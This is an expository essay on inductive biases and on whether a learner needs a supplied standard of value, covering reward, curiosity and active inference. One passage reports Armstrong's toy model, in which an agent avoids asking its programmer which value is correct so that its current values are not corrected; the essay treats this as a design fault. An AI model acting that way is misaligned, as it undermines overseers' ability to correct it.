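Simplicity bias depends on a neural network's design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave untrained networks two coordinates as input and plotted the output as a greyscale picture. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged, almost always produced smooth pictures, however many layers they had and however large their weights were. With tanh or sine units, the pictures became more intricate as layers were added or weights grew. Residual connections, a common design feature that lets signals bypass a layer, made the pictures simpler.

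They also built a network with no preference between slowly and rapidly varying functions, and its pictures looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless. It is probably about as close as anyone will get to the unbiased learner that Mitchell argued could not generalise.

A bias towards simplicity can also be wrong for the task. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number and determine whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. In the harder versions, where the answer flips more often as the sum grows, ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other units, scaled to suit the task, could learn every version. In another test, each training picture combined a digit with a coloured band whose intensity matched the digit's value,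 and the networks most biased towards simplicity relied on the colour. Similarly, if every collision in a set of street photographs happened in the rain, a network might learn to detect rain instead of collisions.

More data may correct such shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that a learner will switch from a simple cue to a complex one once the better fit saves more bits than the extra complexity adds, and their experiments support this. But more data helps only if the complex cue fits it better. If rain and collisions always occur together in the photographs, more photographs with the same pattern will not correct the shortcut.

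The training rule adds its own bias. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared gradient descent with picking at random among all the parameter settings that fit the training data. Their networks allowed only +1 and −1 as weights, and they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how random picking would perform. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, a typical random fit got 28.5% of new digits right and gradient descent got 58.7%, where guessing would get 10%. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also generally shrank with more data in the other designs they tried. The training rule therefore matters, at least when data are scarce, contrary to some researchers' claim that the architecture explains nearly everything and the training rule is a detail.

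This bias still depends on people. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs and similar components became popular because researchers kept what worked on real data. If so, even an untrained network's design reflects many earlier experiments on real data.

### Does the world share the preference?

A bias towards simple rules is useful only if the rules worth learning are simple too. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they usually are, even in unrelated fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a meaningless picture with one pixel per entry. A small network of a type designed for photographs still learned to classify the rows well. The layout of the pictures could not have helped it, so the researchers credit its general bias towards simplicity.

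They also generated sequences of ten binary tokens from untrained copies of the language model GPT-2. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more likely than irregular ones, and pretraining strengthened this preference. An untrained copy can therefore guess the next token better than chance if the sequence is simple. Its average accuracy over all possible sequences is still exactly one half, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

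This is good evidence that common network designs suit the problems people give them. It doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because the evidence comes from past data, and researchers tend to collect data about things they expect to be predictable.

How much does a designer have to get right? Less than one might think, according to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. A restriction bias rules some answers out, as the two-input network ruled out the sensible warning. Wilson recommends soft biases, which rule nothing out but make some answers cost more. One example is fitting points with the curve w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵ while minimising

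error on the data + Σ γ^j w_j²

where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on the x term and 32,768 on the x¹⁵ term. If the points lie on a line, the fitted curve stays straight. If they follow a complicated path and there are enough of them, the better fit is worth the penalty. In Wilson's tests, this curve did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order curve, for every amount of data and every problem.

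Soft biases can be so permissive because the guarantee for a finite list of candidate rules extends to infinite lists. Give each rule h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. On the same assumption about old and new cases, after n examples and with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Even for a rule with a prior weight of only 2^(−100), the gap between its error on the examples and its error on new data is at most about 0.06 after 10,000 examples, at 99% confidence. A learner can therefore give the right answer a tiny probability at first and still learn it, as long as wrong answers that fit the data equally well don't start with much more probability.

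### Learning from a single puzzle

With the right design, a network can learn something from very little data. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a system for the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as shifting every object one pixel to the right, turns the first grid into the second. It then shows one grid whose partner is missing. CompressARC starts with 76,000 random parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving.

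Training searches for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns a numerical code into a full set of grids, and the loss is the information in the code plus the information needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The loss does not include errors on the missing grid, which the network fills in using whatever compact description it has found for the others.

In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 training steps the network reproduced the lines. After 200 it filled the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350 it put the right colours in the right directions. In the finished code, Liao and Gu found the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions.

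CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes of training per puzzle. A U-Net, a standard image network, solved 0.75% when trained on each puzzle's example pairs.

Much of that difference comes from what the designers put in. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours changes the answer in the same way. They gave it an operation that shifts things by one pixel, and separate storage for facts such as which colour goes with which direction. They consulted the benchmark's public training puzzles while designing it, and it scored higher on those, at 34.75%. The design also explains its failures, such as being able to extend a pattern over short distances but generally not long ones. The result refutes the idea that such puzzles require massive pretraining. It is weaker evidence that a system can manage without human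 knowledge, because Liao and Gu built some of their own understanding of the puzzles into the architecture.

### Installing a prior by practice

Designers who can't write a prior into the architecture can train it in, without a large collection of human text. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They started from a Bayesian model, which has an explicit prior over possible languages and can learn from few examples but works poorly on ordinary text. They drew many small artificial languages from that prior and trained a network on them, adjusting its starting parameters so that it could learn each new language quickly. The resulting network could learn new formal patterns from little data and aspects of English grammar from natural sentences.

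This kind of success does not prove that the network acquired the intended prior. Practice might instead have given it a mechanism, such as a way of counting, that many of the languages need.

Practice material can be even more abstract. A short program can print endless strings of correctly nested brackets. A language model that trains on these strings before it sees any text has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader tracks an unfinished clause. The programmer decides which patterns the model will encounter but doesn't have to supply any sentences.

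### Possible and impossible events

A preference for simple patterns contains no facts about children or vans, but a learner can get some facts of that kind by predicting what it observes. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido and colleagues (2025) studied V-JEPA, a model that trains on natural videos by predicting a learned summary of each missing part instead of every pixel.

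Their test came from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. An experimenter shows the model two similar clips, one possible and one not. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen lifts the ball is either there or gone. If the model's prediction error is larger for the impossible clip, the model has told the two apart. V-JEPA did this better than untrained networks, without any training on the task. The untrained networks also had an architecture and random starting values, so the improvement must have come from training on video.

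Some psychologists think that infants are born with core knowledge about objects. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire intuitive physics without such built-in knowledge, but they acknowledge that V-JEPA is not accurate under all conditions and that its success depends partly on its size and the choice of videos. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, expresses more doubt about how much can be learned from video alone.

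V-JEPA's judgement here used no human ratings, but it concerns what is plausible, not what is good. The word "should" can express either. In "the ball should still be behind the screen", it states an expectation, and a large prediction error shows that the expectation was violated. In "the van should stop for the child", it states what would be good, and the van could fail to stop without causing a large prediction error.

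If a model assigns an event probability p, the event's surprise is −log₂ p bits. A van hitting a child and a passer-by finding a banknote would each score about 10 bits if the model gave each a probability of one in a thousand. If the van vanished just before reaching the child, the surprise would be far greater than for a collision, even though anyone watching would be relieved.

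## The argument that a standard of better and worse must be supplied

Anyone who felt relief when the van vanished would already prefer a living child to a dead one. The standard thesis holds that a learner cannot get such a preference from prediction alone, however accurate its predictions become. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Learning to evaluate means changing towards what counts as better.
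2. Observations do not settle what counts as better.
3. An untrained system contains no standard that settles it.
4. So something must supply a standard before the system can learn to evaluate.

### Why learning needs a measure of error

Premise 1 is close to a definition. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (Vedaie, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) adopts Mitchell's textbook account that a program learns if experience improves its performance at some task, according to some performance measure. Without the measure, a change in the program does not count as learning. Similarly, Petersen argues in *Machines learning values* (2020) that if cosmic rays or a dull hammer rearranged someone's brain and happened to improve it, that would not be learning, because no feedback compared how things were with how they should have been.

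If learning always means improving by some standard, a system cannot learn its most basic standard. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen above its knights, but only because keeping the queen usually helps it win, and it will sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. To learn a final goal other than winning, AlphaZero would need another standard by which the new goal was an improvement, and that standard would then be its real final goal.

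Yet people do seem to learn new final goals. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer, and most readers would say that he learned something. Petersen argues that a final goal can start out vague and become more specific through learning. Scrooge may have wanted happiness all along and been wrong about what it involved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a similar example of an AI whose goal is to realise whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. The AI's beliefs about this goal change while the goal itself stays the same.

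Choosing between rival ways of making a vague goal specific still requires a standard. Petersen suggests coherence, which means adjusting goals and beliefs together until they conflict as little as possible. Someone who can't reach some grapes may fetch a ladder or stop wanting them, depending on what else they want and believe. This method doesn't require any single goal or belief to stay fixed.

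Petersen accepts that coherence itself then becomes the fixed goal, and that no agent could seek coherence alone. An agent needs some directives to reconcile, such as a drive for food. So learning can make a vague standard precise and change it in ways its designer did not foresee, but it needs some standard to start from.

### One chamber, two jobs

A small example supports premise 2. A laboratory chamber can be cold, mild or warm, and every hour a controller heats or cools it. The table gives the chance of each result.

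| State now | If the controller heats | If the controller cools |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | mild 0.9, cold 0.1 | cold 1 |
| Mild | warm 0.9, mild 0.1 | cold 0.9, mild 0.1 |
| Warm | warm 1 | mild 0.9, warm 0.1 |

Suppose the controller knows this table exactly, so further observation of the chamber cannot improve its predictions. One technician wants to store vaccines and sets the reward at 1 for every hour that ends cold and 0 otherwise. Another wants to grow bacteria and sets the reward at 1 for every hour that ends warm and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to cool in every state under the vaccine reward and to heat in every state under the bacteria reward. Starting from mild, two hours of heating earn an average of 0.9 + 0.99 = 1.89 under the bacteria reward and nothing under the vaccine reward. Two hours of cooling earn an average of 1.89 under the vaccine reward and nothing under the bacteria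 reward. The table is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which policy is better.

### What a constant reward teaches

A third technician might refuse to take sides and set the reward at 1 every hour, whatever the temperature. To see what the controller would learn, take a common method for training agents, the policy gradient. It changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[R ∇log π_θ(a|s)]

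Here π_θ(a|s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, R is the reward that follows, J is the expected reward, and E is an average over what the agent might do. ∇log π_θ(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely. In effect, the agent tries an action and then makes it more likely in proportion to the reward.

Now let R be the same number c for every action. In any state,

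Σ_a π_θ(a|s) c ∇log π_θ(a|s) = c Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) = c ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π, and the second because the action probabilities always add up to 1. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) uses the same derivation to show that subtracting an amount that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

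For example, suppose a single parameter sets the controller's chance of heating a mild chamber through the S-shaped logistic function, and that chance is now 0.8. Then ∇log π is 0.2 for heating and −0.8 for cooling. If both actions earn a reward of 1, the expected change in the parameter is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If only heating earns the reward, the result is 0.16 and the controller will tend to heat more; if only cooling does, it is −0.16 and the controller will tend to cool more.

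The result holds on average, but in a single run with a constant positive reward, each update makes the latest action a little more likely, so the controller can drift toward one action by chance. Some methods for training language models also remove this drift, by sampling several answers to the same prompt and subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) analyses this technique. If every answer earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the reward produces no update.

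A reward can also be the same at every step and still vary in total. In an example from the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes. The total depends on how long the robot takes, so it learns to escape quickly. The designer supplied the standard of better and worse by ending the penalties when the robot escapes.

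The formula can also be used to answer the objection to premise 2 that rewards are among the things an agent observes. The technician's ones and zeros work as a reward only because the update multiplies by them. If a controller received them just as an extra sensor reading, it could learn to predict them perfectly and still have no tendency to increase them.

### Finding an "ought" in the data

The chamber contains no people, but letting a learner watch some would not be enough to give it a standard. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes a result that nobody can work out what an agent wants from its behaviour without assuming something about how rational it is. A technician who always cools the chamber could be a perfectly rational person who wants it cold, a perfectly irrational one who wants it warm, or someone with no preference. Favouring simple explanations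 does not help, because these are among the simplest available.

Suppose the controller overcomes this problem and correctly concludes that the technician wants the chamber cold. It has then learned another fact, which a saboteur could use to ruin the vaccines. David Hume, whose problem of induction lies behind the prediction thesis, also made the classic version of this point. He noticed that moral writers moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step.

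The philosopher Luca Rivelli argues in a paper in the proceedings of IACAP/AISB's *Joint Conference on Philosophy of Computing and AI* (2025) that books about ethics don't supply the missing standard, even though they are full of "ought". For a model in training, "lying is wrong" is a pattern of words that occurs in certain contexts, and predicting the pattern is not the same as being committed to it. The books also contradict one another. If developers include only the ones they agree with, they have chosen the standard themselves, and if they include everything, nothing in the collection establishes which theory the model should follow.

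Rivelli combines this with two other obstacles into what he calls the ethical no-free-lunch principle. The first, drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems, is that a learner needs biases, and in ethical matters the choice of bias is itself an ethical choice. For example, a hospital might use a model to flag patients as high-risk only when it puts the probability at 0.80 or more. A threshold that high avoids false alarms and saves money, but it misses more patients in the early stages of illness. The second is the "ought-is gap", the difficulty of applying an abstract principle to a particular case. According to Rivelli, doing so requires hearing from the people affected. He considers this the weakest of the three obstacles and thinks that machines that keep learning from their surroundings could partly overcome it. He concludes that machine ethics learned from data always needs human choices,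 before or after training.

Rivelli is right that data do not justify a norm, but a model could acquire one without anybody justifying it. A model trained on every ethical text in a library would still give some moral answers more often than others, depending on which views are common and how the network generalises. Nobody would have selected that mixture, and it might be a bad one, but it could guide the model's answers. Likewise, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs a bias, but not that a person must choose it. Rivelli counts implicit choices as human choices, which makes the principle hard to refute but also much weaker, because whoever collected the library's books need not have had any view about what a machine should value.

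### Habits and goals

An untrained system's behavior can look like a preference without being one, so its activity does not count against premise 3. A controller with random parameters might heat the chamber most of the time, as if it preferred warmth. An engineer could test this by swapping two wires so that the "heat" command cools the chamber. A controller that was pursuing warmth would eventually change commands, but the untrained one would keep issuing the same command as the chamber got colder.

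Petersen uses a similar test, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nobody thinks that an ordinary paperclip machine wants to make paperclips, because it makes none if the wire arrives crooked. If it looked for more wire, protected its power supply and experimented with new designs, it would be reasonable to say that it wanted to make paperclips.

Random parameters could still provide a real standard if an engineer connected them to the controller's training. Suppose the engineer feeds the chamber's temperature to a second untrained network and uses that network's output as the controller's reward. The controller will learn to bring the chamber to whichever temperature the second network happens to score highest. If someone swaps the wires and training continues, it will learn to issue the other command. The controller now has a goal that nobody picked, so the argument can show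 only that something must connect a standard to the process that changes the controller, not that somebody must choose the standard.

### Achilles, the Tortoise and the rock

It might seem easier to tell the system what is good. The reason this fails for a system with no standard goes back to a short dialogue from 1895 by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise gives Achilles two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

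- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third length.
- (Z) So those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Months later he is still writing, and the list has passed a thousand steps. Adding another premise cannot help, because the Tortoise lacks the practice of drawing conclusions from premises.

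The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this to values in *Created Already in Motion*, on the site Read the Sequences. He uses an invented word, "fuzzle", to keep readers from bringing in their own reactions to "good". In his example, a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It also believes that there is a toddler on the tracks. It can work out that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but this conclusion won't affect its behaviour unless it also has a mechanism that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part that controls action.

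Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle beliefs is fuzzle does not help, because that belief also needs the mechanism to produce action. A proof that minds with the mechanism are more fuzzle than minds without it would not help either, unless the mind hearing it already rewrites itself whenever it finds a more fuzzle design. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't argue fuzzleness into a rock." The builder of Turing's child machine likewise had to arrange for it to act on the imperatives it derived.

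The regress argument is convincing, but it doesn't fully establish the standard thesis. It shows that a mechanism has to turn some beliefs into action, but not what those beliefs must be about. A builder could connect beliefs about what is "fuzzle" to action and let the system learn from other people what is fuzzle, so very little would have to be built in.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, adds that a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. This is true of an agent that has to act in order to learn, for example by asking a question or opening a door. But an engineer can train a network on photographs even if the network has no motivation, because the training procedure changes its parameters. That procedure serves as the mechanism that the rock lacks.

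### What "outside" means

People often state the conclusion as "the standard must come from outside the system." That can mean at least three things, and the argument supports only one.

- Outside the learning rule. The policy-gradient formula contains R but does not fix its value. The same rule trains the vaccine controller and the bacteria controller, so something other than the rule has to determine R. The argument does support this.
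- Outside the body. A robot could carry a battery gauge and a circuit that turns a low charge into a negative reward. Its standard would then be inside its own casing.
- From a designer. Animals have hunger and pain because of evolution, and no designer had to decide that injuries should count as bad.

Reinforcement learning adds to the confusion by placing reward in the agent's environment. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, so a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and skeleton are outside the agent. They assume that reward is physically computed inside the body, but they place that computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and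 still find its task difficult, just as a person may know how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

The constant-reward result shows why the convention makes sense. If an agent could set its own reward, it could give itself the maximum whatever it did. Every action would then earn the same reward, and the agent could no longer learn from it what to do in the world.

The convention does not show where standards come from. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) treats the boundary's position as a subjective choice and develops an analysis whose guarantees do not depend on it. Vedaie and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Sutton and Barto's textbook, that reward originates outside both agent and environment and seems to require a third party who creates the problem. They rely on the textbook's statement that the reward signal is "your way of communicating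 to the agent what you want achieved", which is good advice for an engineer but not evidence that someone created every reward.

### Revising the starting point

The AI researcher Michele Campolo agrees that a designer has to supply a first standard but thinks the system can later change it. Campolo's *Free agents*, posted in December 2023, describes an agent with a world model and an evaluation, which gives each state of the world a number. The designer chooses the first evaluation, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The agent can also perform "mental actions" in a private workspace, such as storing, comparing and combining pieces of information. It learns to use these actions as it learns everything else, because they help it get what it currently values. Once it can reason this way, it can reason about its evaluation and change it, as a philosopher may come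 to act differently after studying ethics.

Campolo considers the objection that an agent might find out what is right and not care, and responds with the example of a robot. The robot starts with fixed rules for action and also stores beliefs about what matters, such as that yellow is the most important colour. At first these beliefs don't affect its actions. A monitoring mechanism looks for conflicts between the robot's actions and its beliefs, and replaces the conflicting rules with actions that fit the beliefs. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones. The belief about yellow is arbitrary, but a free agent's beliefs would come from reasoning it had learned. The monitoring mechanism is what Yudkowsky said a mind must already have, and Campolo admits that an agent with such an added mechanism is arguably not completely free.

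In a comment on *Free agents*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that Campolo shows little interest in the initial evaluation, which Byrnes regards as "extremely central". He suspects that Campolo expects agents to end up with much the same values wherever they start, and he disagrees. As a counterexample, he recalls stories of attempts to teach people with sociopathy to care about others, which left them better at understanding ordinary people's values and at manipulating people. Campolo replies that some convergence is likely, but that experiments are needed to find out how much, and from which starting points.

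Armstrong's paper contains a small model that supports Byrnes. An agent gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two standards, one that counts cakes as good and one that counts deaths as good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which standard is correct. It already expects the answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong treats this as a design fault and works out conditions for avoiding it, but an agent with the fault would act on its current values to keep them from being corrected.

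Campolo's own examples also depend heavily on where the agent starts. In one, a robot with a brain much like a human's, including pleasure, pain and empathy, goes through an ordinary school education. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants, which Campolo takes as evidence that intelligent agents' values are not arbitrary. But the robot starts with human drives. Byrnes can agree that human values are not arbitrary, since people have so much in common, and still hold that a mind with different drives could end up with any values.

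Suppose experiments did find that agents with different initial evaluations converge. For example, two agents start by valuing something at 0 and 10, and each round of reasoning halves each agent's distance from 6. After ten rounds they differ by less than 0.01, so their starting points hardly matter. But something determined that they would meet at 6 rather than 3. If it was the way the designer built their reasoning, the designer supplied the standard there instead of in the initial evaluations. Nobody had to supply it if any sound reasoner with the same facts would arrive at 6.

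### The moral realist's answer

Moral realists hold that some things are better than others, whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, premise 2 may be false, because a complete account of the facts would include facts about what is good, and a good enough reasoner might discover them. The chamber's table leaves out whose vaccines these are and who will die without them. A realist can say that a description that included all of that would settle what the controller should do.

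Armstrong replies that an agent could have any motivational structure, so it could ignore the true morality even if there were one. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects that thesis. According to Campolo, Totschnig argues that an agent's understanding of the world affects both how it understands a goal and whether it considers the goal valid, so a fully general intelligence cannot keep its goals separate from its reasoning. Campolo thinks this goes too far because it implies that only one kind of design could produce general intelligence.

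Armstrong's reply works against a realist who thinks moral truths are like truths about distant galaxies, which a person can know and not care about, because a controller that learned such a truth would still need a mechanism to act on it. The reply does not work against a realist who thinks nobody can fully understand what suffering is without being moved to prevent it, because that view denies that an agent could understand the truth and ignore it. Campolo points out that even the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom stated it, allows for moral facts of this kind. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, and an agent could have that skill without fully understanding the moral facts.

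If moral truths motivate everyone who understands them, a sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone to tell it what is good. But it would have to become capable first. A network with random parameters has no concept of suffering, so a truth about suffering cannot motivate it until training has given it that concept, and training cannot begin without some standard for what counts as an error.

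## Curiosity, drives and evolution as sources of evaluation

A standard for evaluating the world can come from within a system instead of from a teacher. A program can calculate a reward from an agent's own states, for example from how wrong its last prediction was, and animals learn from hunger and pain without anyone scoring their behaviour. If any system can evaluate the world unaided, it is probably one that learns from internal signals like these.

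### Rewards from the agent's own states

Researchers call a reward of this kind intrinsic. The simplest version, prediction-error curiosity, rewards surprise. At each step the agent observes x, takes an action a and then observes x′. Its reward is

r = −log₂ p(x′ | x, a)

where p is the probability that its world model gave to x′, so the agent learns to go where its predictions fail.

Information gain rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. Let p(θ) be the probability it gives to a hypothesis θ about how its world works, and p(θ|D) the probability it gives after seeing data D. The reward is

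IG = Σ p(θ|D) log₂ [p(θ|D) / p(θ)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. Data that leave the agent's beliefs unchanged earn nothing. Learning progress is a cheaper substitute, the amount by which the agent's prediction error has recently fallen.

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has. One version is H(a|x) − H(a|x, x′), where H is uncertainty in bits. This is the uncertainty about which action a the agent took in state x, minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the resulting state x′.

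Suppose a robot has three controls, each of which turns a lamp red or green. The first is a button that picks the colour by a fresh coin toss each time, and the robot knows this. The second is a button that always gives the same colour, but the robot does not know which, so it assigns red and green a probability of 1/2 each. The third is a switch with a red position and a green one. The robot already understands the switch and uses both positions equally often. The table gives the reward in bits for each control taken alone.

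| | Coin button | Fixed button, first press | Fixed button, later presses | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximises surprise will end up pressing the coin button forever. One that maximises information gain or learning progress will press the fixed button once, and one that maximises empowerment will choose the switch. None of these four measures would change if a red lamp meant that a gas valve had opened.

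### Playing games out of curiosity

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) was the first large test of agents with no reward except surprise. It covered 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. The agents never received the game score, which the researchers used only to measure the results. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals part of the objective. In Breakout, for example, an agent can score highly just by learning to stay alive.

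The curious agents beat a randomly acting agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how their world models summarised the screen. The Mario agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software broke down.

In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict. The agent therefore learned to avoid dying, although it received no penalty for dying.

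Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because designers build games so that progress brings new things to see. If so, the people who designed the environments influenced what the agents learned, even though nobody scored them. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (*Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, 2020) checked how closely intrinsic rewards track game scores and human play. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft, over about two billion steps. Some agents had trained on the score, some on curiosity and some on both. One acted at random and one did nothing. The researchers calculated each agent's information gain, empowerment and input entropy, which is high when an agent sees many different screens about equally often. They measured an agent's similarity to human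 players by how much the screens it saw overlapped with the screens people saw.

| Correlation with | Empowerment | Information gain | Input entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Similarity to human players | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The game score correlated at 0.67 with similarity to human players, so seeing a wide variety of screens was a better sign of humanlike play than scoring points. But the figures come from only 26 pairings of an agent with a game, and the similarity measure ignores which actions the players chose. The agent that did nothing came last on every measure, which helps raise all the correlations.

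An agent can also rate high on these measures without succeeding. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long-term planning, one agent trained only on curiosity had the highest empowerment but scored almost nothing. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy and information gain, probably because swinging the camera around produces many different images.

### The noisy TV

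A television that shows random static is a trap for an agent that seeks surprise, for the same reason as the coin button. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where agents were rewarded only for reaching the last room. Without the television, agents that lacked curiosity never found the last room, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

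Better prediction cannot solve this problem. If the channels are truly random, even a perfect world model cannot predict the next one, and the average reward for changing channels equals the entropy of the channels.

Recent work has mostly turned to learning progress, an idea researchers proposed decades earlier. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which discusses curiosity in language-model agents, describes this as a shift from what surprises an agent to what it is coming to understand. People may work similarly. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), research suggests that how quickly uncertainty falls motivates people more than the uncertainty itself.

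Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one network to predict the next observation and another to estimate the error the first network's previous version would have made. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. Static stays equally unpredictable after each update, so it soon earns no reward.

One of their tests used a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. They then added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. With this noise, the share of cells visited by a curiosity method of the kind Burda and colleagues had used fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. The new method's share fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%, but it explored less than several rivals when there was no noise.

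Calling the noisy TV a failure assumes a standard that the agent does not have. An agent that keeps changing channels earns a very high reward. Researchers call it stuck because they wanted it to explore the maze, and they changed the reward accordingly. Similarly, a van rewarded only for learning progress might earn a high reward from its first collision, so its designers would have to add something to the reward to prevent one. A language model trained with its own confidence as the reward also depends on someone's decision that confidence should count.

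Curiosity therefore replaces a judge of each action with a general rule for rewarding actions. This saves a lot of work, because the same one-line formula was used in 54 environments. But the rule itself still needs a source, in line with the standard thesis.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is an attempt to do without reward. An agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit what it senses, and acts to make what it senses fit its expectations. For example, a person whose body "expects" to be at 37 °C puts on a coat when it gets cold. Perception and action both reduce free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the agent's surprise.

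To plan ahead, an agent estimates the free energy that each course of action would lead to. Part of this estimate favours actions that bring information. The part that directs the agent towards its goals is called risk:

risk = Σ Q(s|π) ln [Q(s|π) / P*(s)]

Here Q(s|π) is the probability that the agent assigns to ending up in state s if it follows plan π. P*(s) is the agent's preference distribution, which assigns high probabilities to the states the agent is supposed to be in. A plan is better when the gap between the two distributions is smaller.

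The laboratory chamber from the argument for the standard thesis shows how the preference distribution P* determines what the agent does. Heating a mild chamber makes it warm with probability 0.9, cooling makes it cold with probability 0.9, and otherwise it stays mild. Suppose P* is 0.9 for cold, 0.09 for mild and 0.01 for warm. Cooling then has a risk of about 0.01 and heating a risk of about 4.06, so the agent cools. If the values for cold and warm are swapped, the two risks are swapped as well, and the agent heats. If P* is 1/3 for every state, both actions have a risk of 0.77, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, just as it would have none with a constant reward.

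Active inference therefore also needs a standard, which it calls preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, point out that designers generally have to specify these preferences in advance, which amounts to designing a reward function. They compared ways of doing this with agents that had to cross a grid of nine squares. Agents given an exact target square for every step all succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards. Those given only the destination were less reliable but learned more about the grid.

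Active inference can also serve opposite goals. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) describes two case studies. In one, the designers made strong sensor signals more probable in the preference distribution so that the system would bend a beam as far as possible. In the other, they made weak signals more probable.

### The dark room

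If designers leave out the preferences and tell the agent only to avoid surprise, it seems the agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Animals instead play, explore and look for food. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

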